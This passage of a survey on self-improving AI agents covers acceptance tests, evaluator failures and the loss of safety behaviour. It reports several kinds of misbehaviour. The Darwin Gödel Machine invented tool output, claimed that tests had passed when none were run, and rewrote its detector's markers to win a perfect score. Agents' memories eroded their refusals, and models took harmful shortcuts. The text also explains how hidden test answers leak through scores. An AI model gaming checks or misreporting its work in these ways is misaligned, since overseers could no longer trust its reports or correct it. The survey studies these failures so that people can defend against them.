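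The guarantee covers each change separately, so twenty worthless changes could still carry up to a 64% risk of at least one false acceptance. PACE also tests whether the new version wins more often than it loses, not whether it fails anything the old version passed. With 14 gains and eight regressions, as in the earlier example, the gate would end with about 1.1 units. With 24 gains and the same eight regressions, it would end with about 66. PACE would accept the second update, whereas PowerPlay's strict rule would reject both.

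In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) combine tests of this kind with an error budget. They prove that the chance of accepting even one change that doesn't raise the system's true average score stays below a chosen level, such as 5%, over the whole run. The theorem assumes that the system fixes each candidate before drawing new test cases, that the measure of success stays the same, and that candidates can't alter the evaluator or the record of the budget. Failed and interrupted tests also use up budget, so restarting the system can't reset the count.

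In a trial of the method on an image classifier, the gate accepted the first candidate, which was 11.9 points more accurate than the current version on 25,000 test draws. The second candidate had scored 0.43 points higher during development, but in the new test it fixed 401 of the current version's errors and made 405 new ones, so the gate rejected it.

Wu and colleagues also simulated 2,000 runs in which a program adjusted its settings for a numerical calculation. When the program relied on a quick check of eight tasks, it accepted at least one change that didn't help in 76.5% of runs. It never did so with the budgeted gate. But the final success rate rose only from 75.8% to 77.7%, and the gate needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. Allowing each change a flat 5% risk also produced no errors, with slightly fewer comparisons.

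In another set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect. Final scores were lower than under the flat 5% rule, and real improvements were harder to detect. With at most 512 comparisons, the gate's chance of accepting one modest improvement was 28.7% at the 5% level and 4.6% at the level of the tenth test. No test that strict could have had more than a 14.6% chance of accepting it with the same number of comparisons.

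*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, a coding agent that uses a fixed error budget. The base model stays frozen, and only a small adapter and the harness can change. Each accepted change comes with a certificate, a record of the evidence that an auditor can check. On 52 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, SEA's added mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. These mechanisms include repeated attempts and self-repair, so the gain can't be attributed to the gate alone. Wu and colleagues point out that the safety of SEA as a whole is unproved, because the system's own changes affect the data that later tests use.

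Reliable tests may also limit how far a system can improve. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a performance ceiling that depends on the resources needed for verification and evaluation. Wu and colleagues find that if a single test can provide only limited evidence for a change, a system with a fixed lifetime error budget will accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever.

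### How many harmful edits a test suite catches

Careful statistics don't help if the tests miss the damage a change causes. Many agents that edit code rely on its existing tests, which programmers wrote for other purposes. *Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such tests protect a harness from an agent's edits.

GPT-5.4 revised eight parts of mini-swe-agent, a small coding agent. Some revisions were meant to preserve the code's behavior, while others looked similar but changed it. For example, a long output can be shortened by keeping the beginning and end and marking the gap. Keeping only the beginning could hide an error message on the last line. Two people checked the revisions, leaving 217 that changed behavior and 253 that preserved it.

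The project's own tests rejected 25.3% of the behavior-changing revisions and none of the others. Tests from the researchers' system, TeSearch, rejected 59.9% of the behavior-changing revisions and wrongly rejected 4.0% of the others. In the component that calls the language model, the project's tests rejected 2.6% of the behavior-changing revisions, and TeSearch's tests rejected 42.1%.

TeSearch has a language model write many test suites. It scores each suite by multiplying the share of the code's lines that the tests run by the share of small, deliberately planted faults that they detect. If several suites tie for the best score, it picks the smallest. Using planted faults favors tests that check details ordinary tests often miss, such as a default value or a separator between two fields. Once the suite exists, testing a revision takes about 3.5 seconds and no calls to a model.

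About 40% of the behavior-changing revisions still passed the tests. The tests also treat the current code as correct, bugs included, so they can reject an edit that fixes a bug. They are therefore better suited to edits that should preserve behavior, such as making the code faster, than to edits meant to change what the agent does.

A test suite can grow along with the system it tests. In *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026), a coding agent revised a workflow over 725 rounds, and the number of tests rose from 165 to 595. Of the 527 updates that changed the workflow's strategy, 493 also changed the tests. Changing both together is good practice when the agent adds a test for each problem it fixes. But the agent could also weaken an old test to let a new strategy pass, so a reviewer has to check the test changes too.

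### Archives and rollback

If a bad change passes the tests, a system that archives its earlier versions can return to one of them. But *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that such a system still selects versions by their measured scores, so the versions it keeps can overfit the tests or lose old abilities. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends combining rollback with held-out regression tests and canary deployment, in which a new version handles a small share of the work before it takes over the rest.

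Removing a single bad change is harder than restoring a whole version, because later changes may depend on it. Shang and colleagues tested this on the agent that had kept every skill, whose score had fallen 12.3 points from its peak by the fifth round. Deleting the eight skills identified as harmful recovered only 1.7 points. For instance, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in the version-control tool Git had led to two more, for merging and rebasing, and the agent still failed four of seven Git tasks when only the original was deleted. Also deleting every skill written under the influence of the harmful ones recovered 6.7 points, but ordinary skill libraries don't keep the records needed to find those later skills.

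Shang and colleagues call this damage irreversible, which is true only if the repair is limited to removing skills from the final library. Going back to a copy of the library from the third round would restore the skills the agent had at its peak, but the agent would lose the 74 skills it had added since, including any good ones.

Rollback also depends on parts of the system that the agent must not be able to change. Pu and colleagues warn that an improvement mechanism that can modify auditing or rollback procedures may make human oversight ineffective. Even a system that keeps every old version needs a way to detect that the current one is worse.

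### Abilities that no test covers

An acceptance test protects only the abilities it measures. Suppose one task in 50 requires a particular ability. A random set of 14 test tasks, the number Shang and colleagues used in their gates, has a 75% chance of containing no such task. Even a set of 40, as in the PACE experiments, has a 45% chance. If the set contains none, a change can destroy the ability without lowering the score. Rerunning the same tests doesn't help, because it only makes the score on those tests more precise.

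Replaying old cases has the same weakness. *SkillCommit* (2026) lets a skill cover more cases only after the broader version passes a replay of earlier cases. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee the skill works on every input it is supposed to handle. Even PowerPlay's strict rule covers only the tasks on its list. Schmidhuber notes that a solver can usually do many things it has never been tested on, and a change can break any of these without violating the rule. To protect such an ability, someone has to add a test for it before a change destroys it.

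## How the evaluator fails

Every acceptance test relies on an evaluator, which is the test suite, benchmark, judge or person that produces the scores. If the scores are wrong, a careful rule for using them helps very little. In an article about their own system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe the dilemma of relying on an evaluator. A fixed evaluator limits progress, because once every candidate does well on it, the scores no longer show which candidate is best. An evaluator that changes along with the system avoids this limit, but a higher score may then mean only that the standard has changed.

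*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) includes a clear case of an evaluator's ceiling. One agent wrote machine-learning papers and another decided whether to accept them. When the reviewer stayed fixed, the search ended with a writer whose 75 test papers were all accepted. But this reviewer matched the real accept-or-reject decisions on only 78% of a set of human-written papers, so its approval was weak evidence of quality.

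### Raising the score without doing the work

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, from the early 1980s, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to explore subjects such as mathematics, and could write new heuristics. It gave each heuristic a number called its worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery. One new heuristic soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat eventually found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. The heuristics could edit Eurisko's code, including any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat added a small core of code that the rest of the program could not change.

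Researchers now call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive-based system that edits its own code, is a modern example. When its language model had to read a very long record of earlier steps, it sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output instead of running the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none.

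Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop these false reports. To detect them, they made the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent could earn one point for avoiding this and, once it had, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model, averaged over three tasks.

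Agent 114 earned the perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits in its line of descent. The second edit replaced the markers that the detector looked for with a differently formatted record, although the instructions said to leave the markers alone. The detector then found nothing, but the underlying problem remained. The comments in the new code mention only a switch to a "structured format", so a hurried human reviewer might well have approved the edit. A rule that keeps the highest-scoring agent would have chosen agent 114 over agent 96, which scored 1.67 without any such trick and whose ancestors had tried honest remedies such as deleting invented tool output.

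Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent while it edited itself. They found that hacking was more frequent when the agent could read those functions, so hiding them helped but did not prevent this case. A search that keeps whatever scores well will also keep edits that break the measurement, even if the agent has no intention to cheat. Such edits may be rare, but a long search is likely to produce one, just as it is likely to accept a worthless change by luck.

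### When checking is easier than producing

An evaluator can be much weaker than the system it scores if the task is easy to check. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,633 by trying the primes in order takes 24 divisions, while checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. A formal proof may take years to find, but a proof checker can verify each step mechanically. A single failing input can show that a program is wrong, but a program may pass any number of tests and still contain a fault.

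Faults are harder to catch when they are omissions, or when catching them takes the same knowledge as doing the work. Iacob and colleagues tested code reviewers on patches for DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. The reviewers could read the task and the patch but not the benchmark's tests. Their practice examples included faulty patches that passed 91% of those tests on average, so a reviewer had to find the small part that was wrong. The search used seven evolved reviewers in turn, and each of the first six accepted more than 80% of the failing patches it judged.

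A model is often a poor critic of its own work, because if it misreads a specification when it writes a program, it will probably misread it again when it checks the program. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes experiments by Olausson and colleagues in which models tried to repair programs they had written. The gains were modest because the models gave poor feedback on their own code. Repairs by a stronger model helped most, and human debugging was much better than a model's own feedback.

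Extra information can restore the advantage of checking. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which describes a system that builds coding benchmarks, compared its grader with deliberately weakened ones. One read only the agent's account of its work, not the code. Another compared the patch with the task description but had no reference solution. Both ranked the results in the same order as the original grader but gave scores between 0.90 and 1.00, leaving almost no room to show improvement.

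The full grader, which had the reference solution, always passed the patch that the project had adopted and never passed a patch that added only a comment. When a patch changed only the first half of the necessary files, the grader passed it between 8% and 28% of the time, so even with the reference solution it did not catch every incomplete patch.

### Judges that approve their own mistakes

Errors in a model's judgment can do more harm when that judgment also decides what the model trains on. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, repeatedly trained code models on programs the models had written. In each round, the current model wrote a pool of programs and then trained on 5,000 of them. The study compared three ways of choosing the 5,000: with no filter, with fixed checks such as whether the program compiles, and with the model's own judgment. In one version of the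 third method, the model gave each program a yes-or-no verdict. Over the rounds, its verdicts grew more favorable while it solved fewer benchmark problems.

The arithmetic of filtering explains how both can happen at once. Let p(c) be the probability that the model writes program c, and r(c) the probability that the filter accepts it. The programs used for training then follow the distribution

q(c) = p(c) r(c) / Z

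where Z is the overall acceptance rate. Suppose that half of the model's programs are correct. A filter that accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the faulty ones has an acceptance rate of 60%, and 75% of what it lets through is correct. If the filter later accepts 95% of both kinds, the acceptance rate rises to 95%, but only half of the accepted programs are correct. The model now trains on the same mixture as it would with no filter.

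Song and colleagues prove that filtering a model's output by its own judgment is equivalent to no filtering once the filter accepts whatever the model tends to write. A compiler can't become more lenient in this way because its rules don't depend on the model, but a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. The fixed checks sometimes slowed the decline, but the models ended up worse than they started with every filter. An evaluator therefore has to be independent of the system it scores and measure the right thing.

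A related bias is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own work, or work like it, too highly. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) linked the bias to a model's ability to recognize its own text. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that it can persist even when the judge's own output is worse. A secondary system with this bias could replace a good human-designed component with a worse one of its own and record the change as an improvement.

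Iacob and colleagues found signs of a similar bias in paper review. A reviewer produced by a search with fixed evaluation criteria accepted 45% of a test set of human-written papers, but between 64% and 86% of the papers written by three AI agents. This is only suggestive, because no human expert judged whether the machine-written papers were worse.

### Standards that move

An evaluator can also change as it learns. In Meta-Rewarding, for example, the judge's grades crept toward the maximum. Evaluator drift is a change in what an evaluator rewards, which means that scores from different rounds can't be compared. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what prevents it. The system in the paper was meant to improve an agent's skills on tasks that have no reliable score, so it had to develop a score too.

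The score combines many small detectors, each for one kind of flaw. The system searches for combinations that agree with the known verdicts on ten reference examples, and it also uses the consensus on examples without verdicts. A separate reference set, which is never used in the search, serves as an audit. The agent's skills and the score then improve together. On programming, database queries and report writing, the agent improved 88% to 110% as much as it did with correct answers or the best available scoring guide.

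When the researchers then removed the safeguards tied to the reference examples, the score collapsed into what they call a "vacuous detector", a check that no longer separates good work from bad. Removing the procedure that adds and retires detectors did not cause this collapse. In this experiment, the fixed verdicts on a handful of reference examples therefore did more to keep the score meaningful than the procedure for refining it.

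Standards can also change by accident. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) regraded recorded runs from a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, using either newer criteria or a rebuilt environment that lacked the customer's tools. Although the agents' actions were identical, scores on the airline tasks changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, and scores on the telecom tasks fell by as much as 82 points. If a self-improving system scored its old version before such a change and its new version afterward, it could mistake the drop in scores for a large regression and discard a good update.

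Pu and colleagues recommend rescoring earlier candidates whenever the criteria change, so that old and new scores are comparable. They add that the new criteria also need validation, since a bad standard can be applied consistently. *Benchmark Factory* avoids the problem by freezing the grader together with the benchmark. Switching to a grader from another model family changed the overall level of the scores, so a pass mark set for one grader would be wrong for another.

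### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which first appeared in June 2026, lets the evaluator change, but only at set times and by a fixed rule. It is named after the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, that a species has to keep evolving because its competitors do. Like Hyperagents, it keeps an archive of versions and lets a meta agent edit them. The meta agent may rewrite both the evaluators and the agents that do tasks in each version.

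The system divides the search into epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator scores every agent, so the scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the edits produce challenger evaluators, which the system tests on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known verdicts. For paper review, the anchor is 100 human-written papers, half of them accepted. At the end of the epoch, the challenger with the best result on the anchor replaces the current evaluator if its result is strictly better.

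The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy instead of the raw percentage. If an evaluator has judged S examples correctly and F wrongly, its score is the 5th percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), which describes how accurate it might really be given those results. Suppose the current reviewer has been right on 75 of 100 papers and so scores 0.67. A challenger that has been right on 8 of 10 scores only 0.53, because ten papers are little evidence, and the current reviewer stays. If the challenger had been right on 80 of 100, it would score 0.73 and replace the current reviewer.

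After replacing its evaluator, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. For example, a lenient reviewer might have accepted 60 of an early writer's 75 papers, and a stricter one 30 of a later writer's 75. If the system kept both scores, the early writer would look twice as good, even if the stricter reviewer would accept only 20 of its papers. The system keeps the papers, so the new reviewer can score them if the search returns to that writer. It also keeps results from fixed tests. In a trial without erasure, a new reviewer barely changed the ranking, and replacements eventually stopped as outdated scores accumulated.

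Rescoring takes computing time, so the system allows replacements only after evaluations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This schedule keeps the total number of rescored results to at most twice the number of evaluations. If the system allowed a replacement after every evaluation, the total could grow with the square of the number of evaluations.

Iacob and colleagues compared the resulting paper writers with one from a search whose evaluator never changed. Each writer produced 100 papers for a panel of four AI reviewers. The table gives the percentage of each writer's papers that each reviewer accepted.

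| Reviewer on the panel | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen, similar search cost | Red Queen, best found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by people | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Reviewer from Hyperagents | 12 | 43 | 40 |
| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64 | 81 | 86 |
| Reviewer from the Red Queen search | 10 | 29 | 31 |
| Average | 21.8 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

The average acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. Most of the gain required about the same amount of search computation; finding the best writer took five times as much and added less than two points. One reviewer came from the same search as the Red Queen writers and could have favored them, but the gain remains without that reviewer, with averages of 25.7% for the fixed-evaluator writer and 43.7% for the best Red Queen writer. However, the reviewers hardly agree on what makes a good paper, since one accepted 86% of the best writer's papers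 and another accepted 5%. The panel had no human members, so the result shows that the new writers are better at satisfying several AI reviewers, which may not mean their science is better.

On olympiad mathematics, the best Red Queen prover's lead over a system designed by people depended on one AI grader that had evolved alongside it. Three graders, including that one, gave the prover an average of 4.33 out of 7 and the other system 4.07. Without that grader, the prover averaged 4.03 and the other system 4.08.

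In programming, the tests provide a firmer measure. On 28 held-out DeepSWE tasks, the Red Queen coder passed 82.1% and the fixed-evaluator coder 75.0%, a difference of only two tasks. The reviewers' verdicts are also unlikely to have produced this difference, because the search found the winning coder while its reviewers were still passing nearly every patch. Iacob and colleagues suggest that the gain may have come from parts that the coder and the reviewer share, since 83% of the accepted code edits changed those parts and work on one could have helped the other.

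### What the replacement rule rests on

The rule for choosing a new evaluator requires its own standard, which in this system is a set of labels fixed in advance: past accept-or-reject decisions for papers and human grades for proofs. If the system could measure accuracy on these labels exactly, every replacement would be more accurate than the evaluator it replaced. If each estimate can be off by at most η, the new evaluator is at most 2η less accurate than the old one. With an error of up to 3 points, a replacement could be up to 6 points less accurate.

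This guarantee covers only the examples in the anchor. Comparing many challengers on the same 100 papers also makes it more likely that one will win by luck, as with any reused test. The larger difficulty is that the anchor papers are human-written, while the reviewer judges machine-written papers during the search. A reviewer could become more accurate on the anchor and remain far too lenient with machine-written papers.

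Iacob and colleagues tried to correct this by also rewarding reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The system collects these papers after each replacement. In later comparisons, half of a reviewer's score comes from correctly accepting anchor papers, a quarter from correctly rejecting others, and a quarter from rejecting the collected papers.

The reviewer chosen in this way accepted 32% of the human-written test papers and 29% to 31% of the papers by the Red Queen writers. Its accuracy on the human-written papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. Iacob and colleagues describe it as equally strict with both kinds of paper, but similar acceptance rates show this only if the two sets are equally good, which nobody checked. The collected papers have no labels, so the rule also rewards a reviewer for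 rejecting any that deserved acceptance.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine paper acknowledges that evaluators can drift if the anchor, the fixed set of labels used to choose them, is weak or biased. Even a good anchor limits evaluators to distinctions that its labels already make. The paper suggests that adding further goals and keeping the anchor only as a guardrail might overcome this limit. The anchor would then affect the score less, and the added goals would need separate evidence that they reward the right things. So far, the system lets the evaluator change but still chooses it using fixed labels supplied by people.

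### Hidden tests and protected evaluators

Designers can hide an evaluator so that the system can't read it, or protect it so that the system can't change it. Hiding it makes it harder for the system to target a known weakness in the scoring. Protection stops edits like the one in Eurisko, but it has to cover the evaluator's inputs too. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the hidden detector relied on markers that the agent's own code produced. If software outside the agent had recorded the tool calls instead, the agent couldn't have removed the records.

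A hidden answer can also leak through shared records. Some graders work out the correct result by replaying the right actions in the environment that the agent used. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* found that this replay had added the grader's actions to the agent's own action list in 68% of 2,334 airline records. An improver that studied those records to diagnose failures would find the correct actions mixed in with the agent's.

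Scores can also leak the answers to a hidden test. If a test has 50 true-or-false questions and the evaluator reports the number of correct answers, the improver could submit one set of answers, then change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. After 51 submissions it would know the whole answer key without seeing a question. Reporting only whether a version passed reveals much less each time, but gives the improver less guidance on what to fix.

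The Red Queen Gödel Machine handles this trade-off by splitting its data. The meta agent can see results on the training tasks, which it needs to diagnose failures. Versions and evaluators are judged on a separate validation set, and the meta agent never sees those results. Since selection can inflate the validation scores, the researchers measured the final agents on a held-out test.

A system that can't edit its evaluator can still game it by finding outputs that the evaluator overrates. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, the agent's evolved skills exploited the scoring guide for reports in this way. A judge outside the loop caught the problem, and one detector fixed it. Another judge, which took the task into account, then compared the new reports with those from before the skills evolved and preferred the new ones in 77% of the pairs it could decide.

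## How safety behavior is lost and flaws are passed on

A language model acquires safeguards, such as refusing harmful requests or asking before deleting a file, much as it acquires other abilities, through training that adjusts its weights or instructions that a designer adds to its harness. A later update can therefore override them, as it can any earlier ability.

A task score rarely shows that an agent has lost safety behavior. If all 100 tasks in a benchmark are legitimate, an agent that refuses every harmful request and an agent that refuses none can both score 80. Losing a safeguard such as asking for confirmation can even raise the score, because the safeguard uses up steps. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) also argues that better performance doesn't establish that a self-editing agent is still safe.

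### Harmless training, weaker refusals

Researchers first saw models lose safety behavior in ordinary fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the replies for harmfulness. After one pass over a collection called Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama 2 7B. The models remained capable at ordinary tasks, so a task benchmark would not have revealed the loss.

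Mixing refusals into the training data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure was 19.7% with 500 refusals and 22.1% with 1,000. Qi and colleagues suggest two causes, catastrophic forgetting and a conflict between being helpful and harmless, but their results don't separate the two.

### Four routes in self-improving agents

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for similar losses in self-improving agents. They use "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended, and they examined four routes by which it can happen: the agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow.

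To study changes to the weights, researchers tested models trained on programming puzzles that Absolute Zero generates itself. Every model became less safe, although the puzzles contained nothing openly harmful. The researchers then repeated the training, tested safety every ten steps, and found that it declined gradually. Safety training afterward raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the puzzle training. Another agent that operates a computer and plans its own practice stopped avoiding phishing sites.

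One coding agent summarized strategies from its past repairs and kept the summaries in its prompt as memory. Its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights had not changed. Telling the agent to treat the memories as references and decide for itself raised the rate only to 66.9%.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. In a simulated customer-service job, one agent behaved well for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to give refunds freely. Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 case histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, and gave them to seven leading models as memories. The models took the harmful shortcut in 71.8% of cases on average, and never without the memories. The researchers wrote the histories to make the shortcut attractive, so the figure measures how easily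 such memories mislead a model, not how often they arise.

The test of tools had 25 pairs of tasks. The agent could build a tool in the first task of each pair and reuse it in the second, where security mattered. Across eight models, the agent acted unsafely in 56% to 76% of the second tasks, averaging 65.5%. In a separate example, an agent built a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. When it reused the tool on medical records, it left in ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient.

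The workflow result is the strangest because the new workflow looked harmless. An automatic search replaced a single attempt at each coding task with three attempts and a step that picked the best one. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the final step favored more detailed answers, and refusals contain little detail. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of the time, all three would refuse only 4.8% of the time, so a step that picked a refusal only when all three attempts refused would produce about the observed drop. Attempts by the same model usually resemble one another, so this can't be the exact explanation, but it shows how a sensible way to raise scores can remove a safeguard.

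### Memories of success and memories of refusal

Memories also make the prompt longer, which can itself change how a model behaves. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from that of the memories' content. Their web agents stored lessons from harmless tasks only, then were given harmful ones. As a control, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful browser tasks the agents carried out.

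| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Longer instructions, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer instructions changed little, so the content of the memories must account for most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues then read the cases where an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behavior. In most of them, the agent had applied a memory of how to do something, such as a sequence of steps, when it should have stopped. In the household version of the test, however, between 18% and 39% of the switches happened because the memories had fixed formatting errors that used to stop the agent from finishing. In those cases, the agent had been safe only because it failed to complete the task, and any successful self-improvement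 would remove that kind of safety.

Real agents also receive harmful requests and remember how they responded. When Zhao and colleagues added memories of carrying out harmful tasks, unsafe acts rose further. The rise was much smaller when they added memories of refusing, either alone or mixed with the others. But the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused some of them needlessly. These experiments used a memory system called ReasoningBank, which Chen and colleagues found often confused requests that needed opposite responses. That weakness may contribute to both the unsafe acts and the needless refusals.

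### Useful habits in the wrong place

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) measures usefulness and safety together. Its agent is a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. The agent first does ordinary tasks and may update its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then freeze it and give it later tasks, each of which it can complete safely. For comparison, an identical agent that never updated itself does the same tasks.

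Self-improvement raised completion of the later tasks from 35.7% to 47.2%. The updated agents failed the safety criteria on 43.9% of these tasks and the unchanged agents on none, but this comparison overstates the difference because the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged agent passed and the updated one failed, to find failures to study. Across all test versions tried in the search, the updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). Even this gap may be somewhat inflated, since the search kept revising tests to make such failures more likely.

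Updates to tools led to the most failures, at 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, so it disclosed them by default. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning before the agent acts. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst on tools, where it caught 54.8%, because the reasoning can look safe when the fault is inside the tool.

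### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can also pass a trait to its student through data that have nothing to do with the trait, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. In their main experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, had it continue lists of random numbers, and filtered everything else out of its answers. They then trained the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the numbers. When asked for its favorite animal, the student tended to name the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues also used computer code and written reasoning as the data, and misalignment as the trait.

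Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians. A Qwen2.5-7B student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers when trained on ordinary numbers, and in about 78% when trained on numbers from a teacher told to love Trump. Inspecting the data would probably not have revealed the teacher's preference, since a classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50.

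The two-weight model used to illustrate forgetting can also show why the teacher and student need a common starting point. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights (1, 0). The trait is tested with the input (1, 1), and both answer 1. Training the teacher to answer 2 moves its weights to (1.5, 0.5). The student is then trained to copy the teacher on an unrelated input, (1, 0), where the teacher outputs 1.5 and the student outputs 1. One step of size 0.5 moves the student's weights to (1.25, 0). Its answer to the trait question rises to 1.25, although it never trained on that question.

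The size of this rise depends on the square of the overlap between the two inputs, because the overlap affects both how much the teacher's new trait changes its output on the unrelated input and how much copying that output changes the student's answer about the trait. A square can't be negative, so copying moves this student toward the teacher's trait or has no effect on it. A student with a different starting point has no such guarantee. One with starting weights (2, −1) also answers 1 to the trait question, but it outputs 2 on the unrelated input. Copying the teacher's 1.5 lowers that output, and the answer to the trait question falls to 0.75. In a real network the argument holds only for small steps, and it gives no estimate of the effect's size.

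Blank, Bhatia and colleagues traced the effect inside language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a fairly constant direction, known as a steering vector. Training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a shift in a similar direction. When the researchers canceled the shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. The shift makes a model talk about cats and also slightly changes the numbers it picks. The change in the numbers differs from model to model, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between different models.

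The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. In one test, a student's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training, but only to 12.9% without them. The effect vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues also found it only with low-rank training. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, Ministral 8B showed almost no effect, and Qwen became less likely to name dogs, elephants or tigers after training on numbers generated by teachers that favored those animals. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models, but OpenAI hasn't published how its fine-tuning service works, so outside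 researchers can't check whether LoRA explains those results too.

Self-improving systems often meet these conditions. R-Zero's teacher and student start as copies of one model, and STABLE trains small add-ons. Checking the student only for the teacher's trait may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for animals, cities and colors in five models, and found that related preferences often rose more in the student than the teacher's own preference did.

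Some flaws escape ordinary checks. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* found that flaws caused by a corrupted benchmark often persisted in later generations of self-modifying agents. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Is data riskier than architecture?

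*Supervising AIs Improving AIs*, a research agenda written by Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler in the early days of GPT-4, tentatively argues that AI systems are riskier when they improve their training data than when they improve their training algorithms (including the network's architecture). Pope gives three reasons. First, a model's behavior comes mostly from its data, while changes to the architecture are usually "value neutral". For example, a design that makes a network learn more slowly doesn't make it more hostile. Second, models could already curate data well but were far from human level at AI research, so self-improvement through data would come first. Third, existing alignment methods would probably still work on a new architecture, perhaps after some tedious tuning.

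Pope is also concerned that bias could compound. If a slightly biased model removes texts it judges implausible from its successor's training data, the successor may be a little more biased and remove more. A bias that grew by a fifth each round would be about six times as large after ten rounds.

The evidence supports the claim that training data are risky, since everyday instructions, programming puzzles and lists of numbers all changed behavior that they did not mention. The training algorithm can also affect whether safeguards and other old behavior survive, even if it favors no particular values. The same numbers pass on a trait when a model is trained with LoRA but not when all its weights are trained, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does.

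The second reason no longer holds, since agents now rewrite their own code. Many of the losses in this section also came from changes to the harness, which the agenda's division into data and algorithms leaves out. A stored memory is a kind of data, but the workflow with three attempts, which removed most of the refusals, is closer to architecture. None of these experiments changed a network's architecture while keeping its data the same, so the argument's central comparison is still untested.

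### Safety as a condition of acceptance

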